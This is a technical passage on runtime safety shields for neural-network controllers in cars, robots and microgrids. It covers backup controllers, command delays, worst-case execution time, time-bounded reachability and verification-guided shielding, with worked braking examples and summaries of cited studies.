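The planner also needs an exact model without randomness, and it took 0.4 seconds per decision, or four of the car's control periods. Faster code would help, but the search grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Plans of five and nine steps eventually led to equally good networks, though nine-step plans did so sooner. One-step plans did much worse.

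### Several backup programs

A planner can't make up for a backup program that recognises too few states as recoverable. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 5 m from a junction that is 10 m wide, and a lorry will cross in 2 seconds. Full braking stops the car after 10 m, in the middle of the junction, just as the lorry arrives. At constant speed, the car is across after 1.5 seconds. If braking is the only backup, this state is unrecoverable, so the shield keeps the car from ever getting into it and the planner isn't allowed to consider it. The proof of the regret bound doesn't account for this restriction, because it compares the planner's choice with the best plan overall. Adding a second backup program that drives on at constant speed makes the state recoverable.

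The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues, whose return condition the previous section described, applies this idea to the delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They tested 24 settings of the backup controller and kept two, one that drives at 1.5 m/s and a slower one that drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states. For each setting, they computed in advance the states from which the controller recovers safely, separately for many narrow ranges of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per setting.

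While driving, the shield estimates the curvature of the path ahead and considers only the curvature ranges that may apply. A state must be recoverable in all of those ranges, but it no longer has to be recoverable on distant sharp bends. Fitting a circle to many path points can miss a sharp corner, while using few points makes the estimate noisy and causes needless overrides.

The shield accepts the network's action if either backup controller could recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If neither could, the recorded controller takes over. During an override, the faster controller replaces the slower one once it can also recover from the predicted state. The slower one never replaces the faster one during an override, so the two can't alternate.

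In 1,000 simulated runs per setting, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The shield with only the faster backup took over at an average of 0.392 m from the path. With both backups, it took over at 0.439 m, which gave the main controller slightly more freedom, under 5 cm. The robot still never strayed more than 0.967 m from the path.

The method of combining curvature ranges does not account for a bend that tightens during the recovery. A state that is recoverable on a gentle bend and on a sharp one may not be recoverable in that case. Controllers A and B from the stability example show why, if they stand for two road conditions and any number above 3 is unsafe. From (0, 1), A and B are each safe alone, but A followed by B leads to (2, 0) and then (0, 4). Corsi and colleagues address a similar problem when they combine shields for separate obstacles.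 They keep only the actions that every shield allows, remove states with no actions left, and repeat until there are no more states to remove.

On the real robot, the pair did worse than either controller alone. The shield predicted the effect of the main controller's action 10 control periods ahead, to allow for wheel slip and other effects the model left out. At that setting, each controller alone kept the robot within 1 m, but the pair let it stray up to 1.11 m, with three violations in 43 takeovers. The violations on the tightest circle happened when control passed directly to the faster controller. Predicting 15 periods ahead prevented all of them.

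Unlike a longer horizon in model predictive shielding, that remedy makes the shield stricter, because the extra steps extend the questionable action rather than the recovery. On the gentlest circle, it reduced the pair's largest deviation from 1.04 m to 0.52 m. The robot left nearly half of the permitted metre unused as a margin for model errors, far more room than the second backup controller had gained in simulation.

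## Decisions that come too late

In the real-robot tests by Jäger and colleagues, the override decision took 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms over 81,749 decisions, well within the 50 ms control period. But when the shield looked only one period ahead, the robot strayed up to 11.4 m from its path, although the limit was 1 m. With the same one-step prediction, the robot had never broken the limit in simulations that followed the model exactly. The model left out wheel slip, acceleration limits and actuator response time. Jäger and colleagues don't separate these causes, but a slow response alone can make a correct rule fail.

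Delays can also arise elsewhere. A measurement is already old when it reaches the computer, the neural network or the shield may be slow to compute, and the command may have to cross a data link. The check is often not the slowest part. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) deals with AI agents that adjust a mobile phone network. The program that arbitrates between the agents adds negligible delay, but delivering a new setting to the base station takes a median of 265 ms.

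### The car, one period late

Suppose every command reaches the car's engine or brakes one control period after the measurement it responds to, and the shield's model does not include this delay. The car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s and already at full acceleration, and the network keeps proposing full acceleration.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Shield's decision | What the car does next |
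|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 10 m/s | accept acceleration | accelerates, on an earlier command |
| 0.1 s | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | brake | accelerates, on the command from 0 s |
| 0.2 s | 9.96 m | 10.4 m/s | brake | brakes, on the command from 0.1 s |

By the time the brakes take effect, the car needs 10.816 m to stop but is only 9.96 m from the wall. That is 0.856 m too little, so the car hits the wall at √(2 × 5 × 0.856), or about 2.9 m/s. If the braking command had taken effect immediately, the car would have stopped 0.586 m from the wall.

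### Predicting the state in which the action will act

The repair is to decide for the state in which the command will take effect. Let s be the measured state, b the command already on its way, and a the network's new proposal. The shield then does the following:

1. Predict p = f(s, b), the state in which the new command will start to act.
2. Accept a if f(p, a) is in the invariant.
3. Otherwise, send the backup program's action for p.

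When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the shield predicts that it will be 10.99 m away and moving at 10.2 m/s when the new command arrives, and that another period of acceleration would leave a margin of −0.856 m. The shield therefore sends the braking command one period earlier than before, and the car stops 0.586 m from the wall.

Under full acceleration, the margin now has to cover two periods instead of one. At 10 m/s this takes

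1.4 × (10 × 0.2 + 0.2²) = 2.856 metres

instead of 1.414, the same margin that SOTER's lookahead over two decision periods requires.

The induction still holds if its claim is about p instead of s. If p is in the invariant at one decision, it is also in the invariant at the next. When the shield accepts the proposal, the next p is f(p, a), which the shield has just checked is in the invariant. When it overrides, the backup program acts from p, and the third condition on the invariant keeps the next p inside. The first command that the shield chooses must also take effect inside the invariant, so the system needs a harmless command to carry out until then.

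Step 3 must use p. This makes no difference for the moving car, because the backup program brakes fully in any case, but it matters for the earlier one-variable system. Without a delay, that system's backup action of −15x changes x to −0.5x in each period of 0.1 s. With a delay of one period, the system starts at x = 0.6 with no command in force. If the program uses the measured state, the next three states are 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2, and the last is outside the invariant, which runs from −1 to 1. If it uses the predicted state, they are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.15.

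With an exact model and a constant delay, this repair does not make the shield stricter. At 12 m, the shield blocks the same acceleration that a shield without delay would block one period later. Of the 2.856 m, 1.414 m accounts for acceleration that the car can no longer cancel. Uncertainty does make the shield stricter, and it grows with the length of the prediction. If full braking slows the car at between 4.5 and 5 m/s², the car's speed is uncertain by 0.05 m/s after one period of braking and by 0.5 m/s after ten. The prediction does not include a pedestrian who steps out in the meantime.

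A variable delay is harder to handle, because the shield has to consider every possible arrival time. The latest is the worst for a car that needs to brake, but a car told to turn into a side street may hit the corner if the command acts too early. Engineers can avoid this by time-stamping each command and holding it until a fixed time after the stamp, which makes the delay constant. Brakes that build up pressure gradually have no single moment at which a command takes effect. The pressure must then become part of the state, and the invariant needs a new proof because the backup program uses the same brakes.

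### A late network and a punctual shield

The microgrid experiments by Damare and colleagues had a real communication delay. Their power-system simulator could run only small neural networks, so they ran their network on a PC off campus. Sending the state to the PC, computing the action and sending it back took 4.34 ms, most of it for communication, while the control period was 3.2 ms. Each action therefore took effect one period late.

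The safety proof still holds under this delay because the override test and the backup program ran inside the simulator. At each decision, the test used the current state and the last action to arrive. The induction holds regardless of why the network proposed an action, so it also covers actions based on an old state.

The network's performance can still suffer. If the car's network is one period late but its shield is not, then at 10.99 m and 10.2 m/s the shield receives the acceleration computed for 12 m and 10 m/s, and rejects it. Given the current state, the network might have proposed braking at 2.1 m/s², which would have passed. A delay before the test can therefore cause extra overrides, but a delay after it can cause a crash. If Damare and colleagues had also run the override test on the off-campus PC, each approved action would have arrived after the state had changed, as in the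 car example.

### Treating a missing answer as a refusal

Sometimes the network sends no action, perhaps because its computer is busy or has crashed. The shield can then treat the missing action as a rejected one. At the start of each period, the shield computes the backup action and makes it the default. The network's action replaces the default only if it arrives and passes the test before the deadline. A time-out is then an ordinary override, which the induction already covers. The stored plan in the Black-Box Simplex Architecture provides the same protection when the backup program is slow.

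Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on real hardware. They divided one chip between two isolated virtual machines. One ran Linux and the neural network, and the other ran the sensors, motors, backup controller and safety monitor under a small real-time operating system. The monitor checked every 2 ms whether the network's side had delivered a fresh message, and missed deadlines triggered a switch to the backup controller.

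The first test system was an inverted pendulum with a control period of 4 ms. Over 10,000 samples, the network took between 0.289 and 3.976 ms to answer, so the slowest answer arrived 24 microseconds before the period ended. The monitor's calculations took only a few microseconds. The second system, a rover, had a period of 100 ms because its laser scanner delivered only ten scans a second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one period. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, it can travel 30 cm in that time, so the distance at which it starts to slow down has to allow for this.

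Tight deadlines can also lead engineers to weaken the rule. The pendulum's monitor tests only the current state, which is unsound without extra margin. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it should test a predicted state, but they left the prediction out because the system had limited time and resources and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The pendulum never became unrecoverable in their experiments, but there is no proof that it can't.

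A default action is useful only if the computer delivers it on time. In the crashes of SOTER's simulated drone, the computer did not. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on how long the test and the backup program can take, known as the worst-case execution time. The average time is not enough because the slowest decision can take far longer. On the delivery robot, it took about 147 times as long as the average one, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap. The time for a polynomial test is relatively easy to bound because the test evaluates the same terms every time, though high-degree polynomials make it slower.

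### Turning distance into time

Some computations, such as Banerjee and colleagues' search for a replacement action, take longer than one control period. To determine whether the system can wait for the result, Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, converts a safety margin into a length of time for which the system is guaranteed to stay safe.

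Suppose the margin h never falls faster than α(h) under the current controller. The time until it reaches zero is then at least

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from 0 to h.

If the car never exceeds 20 m/s, its margin never falls faster than 1.4 × 20 = 28 metres per second, whatever the network does. A margin of 2 m therefore lasts at least 2/28 s, or 71 ms. At 10 m/s the same margin would last 141 ms under full acceleration, so the bound underestimates the time, but computing it takes only one division.

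Malik uses this time to schedule the computation of a new controller. Let L be the longest possible delay from the start of the computation to the handover, and Δt the time between checks. The scheduler follows three rules:

- Start the computation when the current controller's remaining time falls to L + 2Δt.
- Accept the new controller only if it passes verification and has more than Δt of guaranteed time itself.
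- Switch to a permanent fallback controller if the current one has Δt or less left at a check.

The first rule includes 2Δt because the scheduler may detect the crossing up to Δt late. More than L + Δt then remains, so even the slowest computation finishes with more than Δt to spare. With L = 20 ms and checks every 5 ms, the rule calls for starting the computation when 30 ms of the guarantee remain. Malik gives the example of a 20 ms computation that starts when the current guarantee has 19 ms left. A scheduler that checks only whether the guarantee is currently valid would start it anyway, and the guarantee would expire 1 ms before the computation finished.

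On a simulated braking task, evaluating this budget took 60.5 times less computation than a method that predicts the motion at run time. The proof assumes the fallback takes over instantly, so on a real car the thresholds would have to include the brakes' delay.

### Reachability with a deadline

Normally, a shield that simulates a recovery has no result until the simulation ends. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) instead computes an overestimate of the reachable states. This overestimate is sound from the start, though rough, and becomes tighter while time remains.

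The car shows how this works. After one period of acceleration from 12 m and 10 m/s, it would be 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s. The shield wants to know whether it could still stop. It divides the braking time into n equal steps and assumes that the car keeps its initial speed throughout each step. This overestimates the stopping distance by a factor of 1 + 1/n:

| Steps | Upper bound on stopping distance | Decision |
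|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.01 m | refuse |
| 8 | 11.70 m | refuse |
| 16 | 11.05 m | refuse |
| 32 | 10.73 m | accept |

The true distance is 10.404 m, so the acceleration is harmless, but the shield still refuses it if time runs out after the pass with 16 steps. Running out of time can never make the shield accept a harmful action, because every pass overestimates the distance. Starting again with twice as many steps each time also less than doubles the computation, since all the passes from 1 to 32 steps take 63 steps in total, compared with 32 for the last pass alone.

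*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applies the same scheme to several machines that each check their own safety. Its soundness result guarantees that the computed set contains every path a machine could follow up to the horizon, starting from its state when the action begins. If the machine moves while the shield is computing, the computation must therefore start from a prediction of that state.

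Bak and colleagues combined the online computation with conditions proved in advance. On an inverted pendulum, they report a usable region 227 per cent larger than an earlier method's. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016), describes the region as "over twice as large", so it was probably 2.27 times the size of the old one, not 3.27 times. It also reports running the computation on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers.

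Stopping early works only if the program stops by its deadline. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a control period of 50 ms. The shield had 25 ms to predict one second ahead. A pass must finish before its result is valid, so the program estimated that each pass would take twice as long as the last and stopped if the next one would not fit in the remaining time.

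It ran on ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee when a program will get processor time. With the 25 ms limit, the car's onboard computer overran in at most 0.03 per cent of checks on average, and the laptop used for simulations overran in up to 2.8 per cent. At 20 checks a second, 0.03 per cent is about one overrun every three minutes. The two computers' rates are hard to compare because a pass ends as soon as it finds a possible collision, which happened often on the narrow real track.

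The racing car met its deadlines but was not safe in every test, because its backup controller had no safety proof. In one simulated setting with two cars, a controller that steers towards the largest gap had no collisions in five runs without the shield but collided in all five runs with it. Musau and colleagues eliminated collisions in later tests by predicting much further ahead, but the backup controller then acted far more often.

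*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (Lübke and Schupp, 2021) addresses the overruns by bounding the worst-case execution time in advance. A single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of iterations, so the program can choose a precision that is certain to fit the time left. The smallest bound on an Infineon microprocessor was 32.861 ms, which would fit into the car's control period of 100 ms or the delivery robot's 50 ms, but not into the 4 ms of the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used.

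### Calling the shield only where the network is unproved

Running the shield less often also saves time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues verify the network in advance on as many inputs as they can and call the shield only for the rest.

The researchers first use random sampling to divide the network's possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that may not be. They then use a verifier called Marabou to try to prove that the network chooses an acceptable action for every input in each region that looks safe. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe. This can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones that are quicker to look up. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which leads to unnecessary checks but no missed ones.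 A further step rewrites the regions as a compact logical formula, but the researchers left it out of the timing tests because it made the lookup slightly slower.

They tested five networks on each of two navigation tasks. The running times are multiples of the time without a shield:

| Task | Decisions that called the shield | Running time, full shield | Running time, guided shield | Time saved |
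|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40× | 13–22× | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 21–71% |

The slowdowns are large partly because each shield had to enforce 1,000 logical formulas. The lookup also takes time. One network called the shield for only 1.3 per cent of its decisions but still took 1.6 times as long as it did without one.

Outside the unsafe regions, the guarantee depends entirely on verifying the network. For Particle World, verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network, and engineers would have to repeat it after any retraining, whereas an ordinary shield works with any network. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the sampling, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. The verified property must also ensure that the next state is recoverable as well as safe.

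The worst-case test that ignores the network's proposal offers a similar saving without verifying the network. When the margin covers even full acceleration, the shield can accept any proposal. Otherwise, it runs the full test. The car would gain little because d − v²/10 is quick to compute, but a shield that simulates a recovery at every step could save a lot of computation.

Either method reduces the average running time but not the worst case. In an unproved region, the computer has to do the lookup and then run the full shield, so the control period must be long enough for both.
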